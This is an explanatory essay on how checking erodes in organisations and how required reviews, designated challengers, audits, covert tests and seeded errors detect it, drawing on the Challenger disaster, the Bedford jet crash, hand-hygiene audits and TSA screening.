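# Audits, designated challengers and required reviews: how organisations keep checking from eroding

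## How checking erodes and what a structural safeguard does

Organisations whose mistakes can do serious harm write rules for checking their work. A hospital requires a second nurse to confirm a dose, a software firm requires a colleague to read new code before it goes live, and a space agency requires a chain of reviews before a launch. Over time, people tend to check less than the rules require, usually without anyone deciding that they should. Researchers have studied this decline since at least the 1970s, mostly by tracing the causes of accidents. Organisations have tried to counter it with compulsory second reviews, appointed critics and outside audits. It is still unclear how well these arrangements work, and whether they work better than asking people to be careful.

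The *stated standard* is the checking that an organisation's rules require, including who must do it and how. *Actual practice* is the checking that people do on ordinary days, and the *gap* is the difference between the two. Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to calculate each dose separately, but on a busy ward the second nurse glances at the first one's figure and signs. The chart shows two signatures either way, so it doesn't reveal the gap. The hospital can rely on *individual vigilance*, trusting each nurse to keep calculating without any outside prompt or test. Or it can add a *structural safeguard*, an arrangement that exposes errors or gaps without depending on one person's continued care.

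### From anomaly to accepted risk

The best-documented case of erosion is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the problem with the joint back almost nine years.

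The standard was strict at first. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, and a 1977 programme requirement meant such systems had to survive one failure, so the joint needed a second ring that could seal if the first did not. Tests that year showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later Marshall accepted that it could not count on the second ring once the joint flexed. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a NASA headquarters official signed a waiver exempting the joint from the requirement.

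In February 1984 a shuttle came back with erosion in two joints. Thiokol calculated that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. NASA kept flying on that margin of about five per cent. In January 1985, on the coldest launch to that date, soot got past a primary ring, and Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the backup ring as well. The predicted maximum by then was 0.070 inches. Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", but its booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

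Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette: NASA lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case expecting to find misconduct of that kind. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. She worked through a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, and found that NASA's rules allowed the supposed violations she examined closely. A launch constraint triggered an extra review but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was a signed form that closed such a review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman in the booster paperwork, also appeared in the paperwork for other components, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining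 risks were acceptable.

Vaughan found that the same five steps recurred across shuttle launches: engineers saw a sign of danger, the organisation officially acknowledged it, engineers analysed the evidence, the organisation officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical limit, and a safe return made that limit a precedent. Engineers then compared each new round of damage with what had been accepted in the last, and the original expectation of no damage stopped being the standard. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that found the joint safe to fly; managers did not impose the process on reluctant engineers.

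The Presidential Commission found gaps in the written record. The 1981 erosion was not discussed at the review for the next flight, and no briefing document for any flight review mentioned the 1985 constraint or its waivers. Challenger flew with no recorded waiver. Mulloy said this was because staff had mistakenly closed the problem in the tracking system five days before the launch. The acceptance of erosion was therefore documented at length, but the last exceptions were documented poorly. This weakens Vaughan's picture of orderly, recorded waivers, though it is less damaging to her main claim that people who knew about the damage sincerely judged it tolerable. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had a different objection when he read her draft, saying "You make us sound like puppets."

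### Two other accounts of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and accident. Managers push work away from financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost. Staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes move work towards the accident boundary, and an organisation has to create any opposing push deliberately. Rasmussen added that this movement is hard to notice in well-defended systems, because dropping one of several precautions has no consequence while the others hold.

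Scott Snook, a US Army officer and student of organisations, coined the term *practical drift* in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines how two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Planners had written rules for the whole operation, but over three years of mostly uneventful flying, each unit had adapted them to its own task. The helicopter crews had come to use a radio frequency and an identification code that the fighter pilots did not expect in that area. Each unit's routines made sense to the people who followed them, but they led to harm when the units suddenly depended on one another and each assumed that the others still followed the original rules. Vaughan's *System Effects* cites Snook's study among the evidence that such gradual slides are common in disasters.

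The accounts disagree about what changes. In Vaughan's, experts meet, weigh evidence and formally accept a little more risk, so the stated standard changes along with practice. In Snook's, the written rule stays the same while practice drifts from it without a formal decision. In Rasmussen's, drift requires only steady pressure to save money and effort, not a shared belief that the new way is safe.

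This affects which safeguard to choose. An outsider could have followed much of NASA's slide by reading the signed assessments in order from 1977, but an auditor who compared the joint only with the paperwork then in force would have found a valid waiver. In northern Iraq, a reader would have learned little from the written plan, and someone would have had to listen to the radio traffic. If Rasmussen is right about the cause, a new check given to an overloaded team will erode as the old one did unless managers also free up time for it.

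### Why nobody notices

The rarity of faults explains much of this erosion. If one item in 200 is faulty, for example, a person who skips a check sees no harm 199 times in 200. The chance of skipping *n* checks without letting a fault through is (199/200)ⁿ, which is 78 per cent for 50 checks, 61 per cent for 100 and about half for 138. A colleague who checks every item also finds nothing 199 times in 200, and spends hours doing it.

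If 20 people each skip 100 checks, they will let through ten faults on average, but about 12 of the 20 will let through none and can truthfully say that skipping has never done any harm. The feedback is even weaker if some faults go unnoticed. If only one fault in ten causes trouble that someone traces back to the skipped check, about 95 per cent of people who skip 100 checks will see nothing go wrong.

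The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, and Vaughan describes how that record strengthened the belief that it was a proven vehicle. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, 24 successes would have been compatible, at the conventional 95 per cent level, with a loss rate of nearly 12 per cent per flight. But the joints were colder at Challenger's final launch than at any earlier one, so the record was even weaker evidence that this launch would be safe.

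Engineers also had to interpret mixed signals. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out that they got no readings from the rings in flight and could inspect the damage only afterwards. They would make a repair after a damaged flight, and several clean flights would then suggest that it had worked. Some damage seemed to come from unusual circumstances that were unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, its regularity made it look normal for the machine.

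### What each safeguard exposes

A *required review* is a rule that work may not proceed until someone other than its author has examined it. It tests a particular item, such as a dose, a code change or a booster. A *designated challenger* is a person or unit assigned to argue against a plan or conclusion. The challenger tests the reasoning behind a decision, which can be bad even when every item it rests on is accurate. An *external audit* is an examination of practice against a standard by people outside the organisation. It may reveal that nobody has done a required check for a year, even if every item produced that year was sound.

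NASA's required Flight Readiness Review was demanding, with four tiers and open argument, yet it kept approving flights despite damage to the O-rings. Reviewers at the top depended on analysis from the project they were reviewing, and that analysis lost detail as it moved up the tiers. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing on the rings named low temperature as a concern. At the highest tier, the briefing was reduced to a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. A review can also test an item only against the standard in force, and by then the standard allowed the rings to erode.

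The managers also reasoned from incomplete data on the eve of the launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings, but the managers looked only at the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. A designated challenger's job includes asking for missing cases, though nobody can know whether one would have asked that night, and there was already plenty of argument. But the commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know the contractor's engineers still objected.

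NASA also had an independent external safety panel, but it visited infrequently. According to Vaughan, a problem reached safety staff only if NASA's own engineers had already classed it as serious. The panel was therefore badly placed to discover that the classification was wrong.

### When the rule is at fault

A gap between written rules and practice can have causes other than carelessness. Rule-writers cannot foresee every case, and some rules outlive their purpose. A checklist may still call for inspecting a part that the manufacturer removed years ago, and staff lose nothing by skipping that line. Workers who want to slow a business down without striking sometimes follow every rule to the letter, which works because normal output depends on many sensible departures from the rules.

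The shuttle programme could not have run without exceptions. More than 700 of its parts were in the same worst-case failure category as the boosters, and a ban on flying with any known flaw would have kept it on the ground. An investigator can therefore learn little from the existence of a waiver and, as the arithmetic shows, not much more from a good outcome. Asking what the check was for, and whether something else now does that job, is more useful. The booster waiver looks bad by this test, because NASA's reviews went on citing the second ring as a reason to accept damage to the first, years after the agency had formally classified the second ring as unreliable.

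Sensible departures from a rule are harder to tell apart from dangerous ones in hindsight. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion before the launch, but Vaughan notes that the Commission called only the seven who had opposed it to testify, which made the decision look simpler than it had been. It is better for an organisation to sort its departures before anything goes wrong. When one proves sensible, the organisation should rewrite the rule, because staff who see an obsolete rule left in place learn that written checks are optional, and dangerous departures become harder to spot among harmless ones.

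### Better at what, and at what cost

Whether structural safeguards are better than vigilance depends on the task. Catching a faulty item, exposing a bad argument and noticing that a standard has moved over five years are separate tasks, and a safeguard may work well for one and do nothing for the others.

Checks take time, and they can also damage what they are meant to protect. To be sure that the O-rings would seal, NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure of the pre-launch leak test in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The extra pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. By the Presidential Commission's count, nozzle joints showed ring damage on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest pressure, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. NASA had also switched to a new putty in 1983, so the pressure may not account for the whole rise.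 But engineers at both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test was contributing to the damage, and they kept using it.

A fair assessment compares a required review with other uses of the same hours. In another invented case, a team produces 1,000 items a month, five of them faulty, and its members catch three of the faults through their own care. A required review at 15 minutes an item takes 250 hours and catches one of the remaining two. Whether catching that fault is worth 250 hours depends on the harm it would have done and on the alternatives. The same time would allow two and a half hours on each of the hundred riskiest items, or about six weeks of one person's work on whatever is causing the faults.

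## Measuring whether checks are done and whether they catch errors

To know whether a check protects it, an organisation needs to measure how often people do the check when the rules call for it, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of the errors present that the check catches when someone does it. Suppose the nurses on a ward do the required second calculation for 80 per cent of doses, and the calculation exposes 70 per cent of the wrong doses they apply it to. The check then stops 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, of all wrong doses. A manager who knows only one of these figures may pick the wrong remedy, because better training in arithmetic would do nothing for the fifth of doses that nobody recalculates, and stricter supervision would do little about mistakes that nurses miss while calculating.

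The multiplication is accurate only if errors are as common among the unchecked doses as among the others. If nurses skip checks only on the simplest prescriptions, less protection is lost than calculated. The loss is probably greater than calculated if they skip checks whenever the ward is busy, because people also make more mistakes in a rush.

### The Bedford crash

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the controls still so that wind cannot damage a parked aircraft (*Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, 2015). They had also skipped a later checklist step that would have exposed the mistake, which was to move the controls after starting the engines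 to confirm that they were free. Gulfstream had fitted an interlock to keep the throttles nearly closed while the gust lock was on, but when investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as the designers had intended. The pilot in command did not realise that the lock was on until he tried to lift the nose.

A recorder on the aircraft held data from the crew's previous 175 takeoffs. The pilots had not done a complete control check before 98 per cent of them. The NTSB concluded that the omission was intentional and habitual. It had little direct evidence of the pilots' motives, but suspected that they had come to value the check less because they never saw it reveal a fault. The two flew almost entirely with each other, and neither had flown with a substitute for more than a year before the crash. Two pilots who always fly together can drift from the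 standard routine in the same way, whereas pilots at a large airline need it because they often fly with colleagues they have just met.

SK Travel, an operator with one aircraft and three employees, looked sound on paper. Under its manual, crews had to complete every checklist and could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two pilots.

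SK Travel had also passed two external audits under a voluntary industry code, the International Standard for Business Aircraft Operations. In the second, in May 2012, the auditor judged the company's safety management system effective. The auditor found that the checklists agreed with the aircraft's manual and that annual simulator tests covered their use, but did not see whether pilots used them in practice, because the company had no flights scheduled during the audit. The pilots may not yet have been skipping the check in 2012, since the NTSB could date the start of the habit only to "some point in the past". The NTSB also thought that an observer in the cockpit might not have seen how far the pilots usually strayed from procedure. The recordings would have shown this, but the company had no programme for reading them.

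### The same check on 143,756 flights

The NTSB could find no figures on how often business pilots in general did this check, so it asked the industry to produce some. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body for companies that fly their own aircraft, responded with *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Its team collected anonymous recordings of 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. They counted a control surface as checked only if the crew had moved it fully in both directions, with an allowance for sensor accuracy.

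Crews checked only some of the required surfaces before 15.62 per cent of flights and none before 2.03 per cent, so they broke the rule on nearly 18 per cent of flights. Partial and skipped checks carry different risks. The gust lock at Bedford held the elevator, the ailerons and the rudder, so a pilot who tried any one of them would probably have noticed it. But a crew that skips only the rudder would miss a fault confined to the rudder.

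News of the crash had a small effect. Before the crash, crews did no check at all on an average of 2.80 per cent of flights. That fell to 1.47 per cent after the NTSB's preliminary report, but by the end of 2015 it had returned to the three-year average of 2.03 per cent. The total rate of non-compliance hardly changed, from 17.66 per cent before the release of the final accident report to 17.58 per cent in the three months after it.

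These figures may make the industry look more careful than it is. NBAA noted that only one per cent of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and operators who choose to monitor themselves may well be more careful than the rest. The published totals are also by month, not by crew, so they can't show whether all crews skip the check now and then or a sixth of crews never do it properly. The remedy would differ, since a general reminder might help crews who skip the check occasionally but would probably have done little at Bedford.

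### What people do when someone is watching

The cheapest ways to find out whether people do a check are to ask them or to count their signatures on a form, but both rely on people's own reports. People forget, some sign for checks they haven't done, and others sincerely believe they do a check properly when they don't. For *Hand-Washing Habits in a Sample of Spanish Soft Contact Lens Wearers*, researchers asked a small group of survey respondents to demonstrate how they washed their hands. Fewer than a quarter did it satisfactorily, even with someone watching. The timing of signatures sometimes reveals false ones. If a nurse signed for 20 separate dose calculations within one minute, most of those calculations did not happen as recorded.

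People behave differently in front of an observer, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it more thoroughly than most organisations because they audit hand washing so often. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) used an electronic system that logged every use of soap and alcohol rub in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months and tracked where the hospital's hand-washing auditors were. The auditors wore white lab coats but did not announce themselves. For 12 audits, EHS Today's *Hand hygiene greatly improves when auditors are present* reports 3.75 hallway hand washes an hour where staff could see an auditor, 1.48 where they could not, and 1.07 in the preceding weeks. The researchers also compared other times and places to rule out the possibility that auditors had come at busy hours.

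The system counted washes but not the occasions that called for one, so these numbers are not compliance rates, and some of the extra washes may have been unnecessary. Other researchers have measured compliance directly and compared the rates recorded by open and covert observers. The rates differed by 7 to 16 percentage points before 2009, and by 30 to 34 points after a new standard for hand washing came in that year.

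*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* tested whether people and sensors count differently by running both at once in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Human observers recorded 64.7 per cent compliance and the sensors 70.6 per cent, so the sensors did not appear to count more strictly. When the sensors ran with no observer present, they recorded 40.3 per cent over 26,421 opportunities. That last reading came from an upgraded system that ran day and night. The different equipment and hours may account for part of the 30-point fall, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

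The gap can be much smaller. *Hand hygiene behavior change* found 97 to 99 per cent adherence by direct observation at a public hospital in New York, and about 91 per cent with an automated system. But the automated system also reminded staff to wash, so it raised the rate it measured, and the two measurements came from different periods. Because the gaps range from about 6 points to more than 30, a manager cannot correct an announced audit by subtracting a standard amount. Announced observation can still find lapses that people don't bother to hide. Observers rode in the cockpit on more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, and the NTSB cites their finding that crews knowingly broke at least one procedure on 49 per cent of those flights.

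Covert observation avoids some of this distortion while it stays covert. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control specialist describes a nurse getting up to warn colleagues in a patient's room: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands". Hospitals that used students as observers found that staff did not recognise them for the first month, but soon worked out what they were doing. Warnings like the nurse's may partly explain why the rate out of the auditors' sight in Srigley's study was higher than in the weeks before, though the researchers' figures are not enough to tell.

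Compliance climbs the longer an observer stays, so the effect of being watched shows up in the data. In the trial reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers used a cover story and kept each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that adherence tends to rise after about that long. An organisation can look for the effect by plotting its own results by minutes since the observer arrived and by weeks since that observer first appeared. The effect also fades, as Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of sight, out of mind*, so regular visits from an auditor are a poor way to keep compliance high between visits.

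Automatic records cover far more cases and run around the clock, but they capture only what the sensor detects. The expert review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports that specialists still widely regard trained human observers as the "gold standard", because a person can follow all five moments in patient care that call for clean hands. A dispenser counts only how often it is used, so somebody has to estimate how often it should have been used. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* based that estimate on a standard patient, although the real workload varied widely with patients' illnesses and the time of day.

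People can also set off a sensor without doing the check. A nurse can press a dispenser on the way past, and a pilot can waggle the controls without attending to how they move. Dispenser presses that don't coincide with a patient visit would suggest that nurses are doing this, as would bottles that last longer than the number of presses implies. Under NBAA's requirement for full movement in both directions, a token waggle counts as a failure, though the requirement can't show whether the pilot was paying attention.

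### How many observations are enough

An auditor who watches a few cases and sees no lapse has learned less than it seems. If people skip a check in a share *p* of cases, one randomly chosen observation finds the check done with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent observations all find it done is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one lapse is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If people skip five per cent of checks, observing 20 checks gives a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one skipped, and observing 59 gives a 95 per cent chance.

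| Share of checks skipped | Chance that 20 observations find a lapse | Observations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

If people skip a proportion *p* of checks, an auditor needs about 3/*p* random observations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one skipped check. Twenty observations with no lapses are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with people skipping up to 14 per cent of checks. At the rate NBAA found, 16 randomly chosen flights would probably have been enough to reveal a lapse somewhere in the industry, and at Bedford almost any single recording would have revealed one.

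The formula holds only if the observer chooses cases at random and does not affect what happens in them. Suppose staff normally skip five per cent of checks but only one per cent when they know someone is watching. The chance that 59 observations include a lapse then drops from 95 per cent to 45 per cent. Random selection also matters because lapses may be concentrated in a few staff. If one nurse in 20 always skips the check and the other 19 never do, an auditor who follows a single randomly chosen nurse through 59 doses has a five per cent chance of seeing a lapse. Spreading the 59 observations at random across all the nurses raises that chance to 95 per cent.

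Collecting more observations also doesn't correct a biased method. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* compared human audits, which covered an average of 255 hand hygiene opportunities a quarter, with an automated system that covered 147,308. A random sample of 255 gives a compliance rate accurate to within about six percentage points, but the human audits of the surgical ward overstated compliance by about 32 points. Ten times as many observations would have reduced the sampling error without removing that bias.

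### Planting errors to see whether the check catches them

Ordinary records rarely show what share of errors a check catches, even if they show how often people do it, because nobody knows how many errors slipped through. One solution is to place a known number of faults, called *seeded errors*, in the work and count how many the check catches.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, tests its screeners on a large scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined TSA's methods in *Aviation Security* (2016). In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag to test whether the screener spots it. Screeners who spot less than a target percentage of these images in a month must take extra training. TSA also uses the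 results to adjust the test. It may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and it reconsiders those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard.

In a *covert test*, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. TSA's main programme ran about 6,500 of these a year. By law, a screener who fails one must stop doing that task until they have retrained.

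A projected image tests only whether a screener who is looking at the screen recognises a threat. A covert test covers more of the process, including the search of the bag or the passenger, so it measures both whether people do the checks and whether the checks work. A failed test could mean that the screener skipped the bag search, or searched the bag and missed the gun, so testers have to record where each failure occurred. In 2016 TSA was introducing a tool to collect that information.

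Artificial errors can distort the result if they differ from real ones. If they are too easy to spot, the tester will conclude that a weak check is strong. Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find rare targets harder to spot, so screeners who see several projected images of guns a week may do better than they would if they saw one real gun in a career. TSA regards this as a benefit and uses the images partly to keep staff alert. That is reasonable, but the score then measures screening with the projections switched on, and is a poor guide to performance on a machine that runs without them.

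Unlike a gun image projected onto a baggage scan, a planted fault in other settings can do real harm if the check misses it. A wrong dose on a real prescription, for example, could injure a patient. Whoever plants such errors needs a list of all of them and a way to remove any that the check misses before they reach a patient.

### What twenty seeded errors can establish

Suppose a team plants 20 errors in work that is due for review, and the reviewers catch 14. The measured detection rate is 70 per cent, but with only 20 errors, luck could have moved the result a good deal either way. The Wilson score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent range of about 48 to 85 per cent, so the reviewers might be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to half of them.

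If the team catches 17 out of 20 seeded errors the next quarter, it has no good evidence that it has improved. If it caught 56 out of 80, the rate would still be 70 per cent, but the range would narrow to between 59 and 79 per cent. The team would need more than 300 seeded errors to narrow the range to about five points either side. A small team can't plant that many without overloading its reviewers, but it can pool results over a year as long as it plants the same kind of error in the same way.

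The result also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If the reviewers found 35 genuine errors along with the 14 planted ones, and they catch genuine errors at the same 70 per cent rate, the work originally held about 35/0.7, or 50, and 15 are still there. Across the range for the detection rate, the number left runs from about 6 to about 38. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. A team can partly test this by planting, in new work, close copies of errors found by customers or at later stages, and comparing the catch rate with that for errors the testers invented.

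### When the test result is too good

TSA keeps its detection rates secret, so the public cannot judge how well its screeners perform, but the GAO report describes in unusual detail how measuring those rates can go wrong. Local TSA staff ran most of the covert tests at their own airports. Some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests, which made headquarters suspicious, so in fiscal year 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. The contractor's results differed from the local staff's at most of these airports, and according to TSA officials, screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. Organisations also use such repeat tests, called *backchecks*, to check the work of external auditors.

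TSA was still looking for the causes, but early evidence suggested that screeners knew when a test was under way. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners would not recognise. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs officers. This could inflate scores without deliberate cheating, although screeners who must leave their post and retrain after a failure have a reason to warn each other. The difference shrank over a further six months of contractor testing. TSA attributed this to better communication with local managers about the results. Managers also have more reason to run tests honestly when they know that someone will repeat them.

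The problem with the projected images was missing scores. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent none to headquarters. TSA had turned the software off on some new X-ray machines because of compatibility problems, and staff had to upload results by hand from some older machines. The gaps were not necessarily attempts to hide poor scores, but TSA had no process for identifying airports that sent nothing, so an airport could have avoided attention by withholding poor results. An organisation that uses automatic tests should count the machines and days with no data before it looks at the average score for the rest. GAO recommended that TSA ensure complete reporting, and later recorded that TSA had done so.

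Scores can also rise or fall because the test has changed. TSA screeners take an annual proficiency test, partly on an unused checkpoint lane. First-attempt pass rates dipped in 2010, when TSA employees took over the marking from a contractor and, according to officials, marked less flexibly. They rose by a similar amount in 2015, after TSA split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on the practical tasks. TSA said the old format had made screeners anxious. That may be true, but the pass rates alone can't show whether screeners were better at finding weapons in 2015 than in 2010. To follow a trend, an organisation has to keep some of the test unchanged from year to year. It also needs some new items each time, because a score that rises only on familiar items suggests that staff have learned those items.

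Accurate test results are of little use if nobody acts on them. When the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran its own covert tests in 2015, the department's secretary called in TSA's leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary findings and ordered a plan to correct the problems, according to testimony by DHS OIG (2015). TSA then put nearly all its screeners through an eight-hour course. GAO noted in a later review that the inspector general's testers again found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. Meanwhile, TSA's own covert testing programme had been sending airports recommendations every six months without requiring them to respond or tracking whether they did. By 2019, according to the security news site HSToday, GAO found that TSA had improved its covert tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

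## What individual vigilance can be relied on for

Asking people to take care needs no equipment or extra staff, so most organisations try it first. Psychologists have measured how long people can pay careful attention, what they tend to miss, and how their attention changes when part of the work is automated. Their results are the baseline for judging a structural safeguard, which is worth its cost only if it catches errors that careful people would have missed.

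### Attention over an hour and over a shift

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept watch. Volunteers watched a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. A telephone call partway through brought the volunteers' performance back up, which showed that they could still see the jumps.

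Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had a single dull task, hospital staff have many, and cleaning their hands is one of the easiest to drop. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. Badges and sensors recorded whether each person used a soap or sanitiser dispenser on entering and leaving a patient's room. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, compliance was 42.6 per cent in the first hour of a shift and 34.8 per cent in the last hour of a typical 12-hour one. The researchers' statistical model estimated an average fall of 8.7 percentage points. Compliance fell faster on busier shifts and recovered more after longer breaks between shifts, and both effects were stronger when people had worked more hours in the preceding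 week.

Tiredness explains only a small part of the problem, though, because staff skipped more than half of the required washes even in the first hour. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* notes that the caregivers knew the recommended guidelines and knew that the system was monitoring them. Compliance would probably have been lower if they had been unobserved. The researchers' estimate of the harm is less convincing. They applied a ratio from a study of Swiss hospitals to calculate that raising compliance by 8.7 points could prevent up to 1.2 million infections a year in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the official figure, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, of just over 700,000 infections in American acute-care hospitals in 2011.

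### Missing what is rare

Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody caught them at once, whereas a baggage screener or radiologist looks at an image that stays on the screen until they choose to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people still missed more targets in this kind of search when targets were rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, people found about 93 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 70 per cent when one image in 100 did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Making targets rarer therefore raised the share that people missed about fourfold.

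People who nearly always answer "no target" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a response bias, which accounts for some of the effect in some circumstances.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. A research session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

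In ordinary checking, a conscientious colleague might look at every item and still miss a good share of rare faults. The earlier example of one faulty item in 200 assumed that such a colleague would catch the fault, but one in 200 is rarer than the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the effect. Making people answer more slowly did not help, which is discouraging for managers who tell reviewers to slow down. Having two people search together did not help either. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. The bursts also produced more false alarms, so people may have become more willing to say "yes" without becoming much better at telling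 a target from a harmless shape.

When real targets are rare, finding a few more of them can mean many more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 35 have cancer, which is in line with North American rates. If radiologists missed 12 per cent of the cancers instead of 30 per cent, they would find about six more. But each percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate would call back about 100 more healthy women for further tests. Whether finding the six is worthwhile depends on how much the false-alarm rate would have to rise.

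### When a machine shares the work

One remedy is to have a computer, which doesn't get bored, watch for problems and a person confirm what it reports. This arrangement is vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The bias can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Researchers call the related habit of monitoring an automated system less than it needs *complacency*.

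*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment that separates this from ordinary inattention. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

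Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen, and only one student followed none. Blind faith doesn't explain their failure to check the aid, because they thought it was right about 81 per cent of the time, less than its true reliability of 94 per cent.

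The aid nevertheless improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than those who did not. On the 12 it got wrong, they gave about six fewer. If people kept relying on the aid as much, it would start to lower the total score once it was wrong on about one event in five. An organisation would want a much lower limit on the aid's error rate if the few errors that get through are the fatal ones.

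In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and traced complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with monitoring the machine. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

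Some training reduces these errors but does not prevent them. In a later experiment, Skitka's group taught some students about automation bias beforehand. These students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as the others. In a separate experiment on a simulated process-control system, people who had met rare failures of a decision aid during training checked it more afterwards, though not enough to remove the risk. Experiencing a machine's errors seems to be more useful than being warned that it might make them. People who review code written by AI tools face a similar problem.

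### Making people answer for their accuracy

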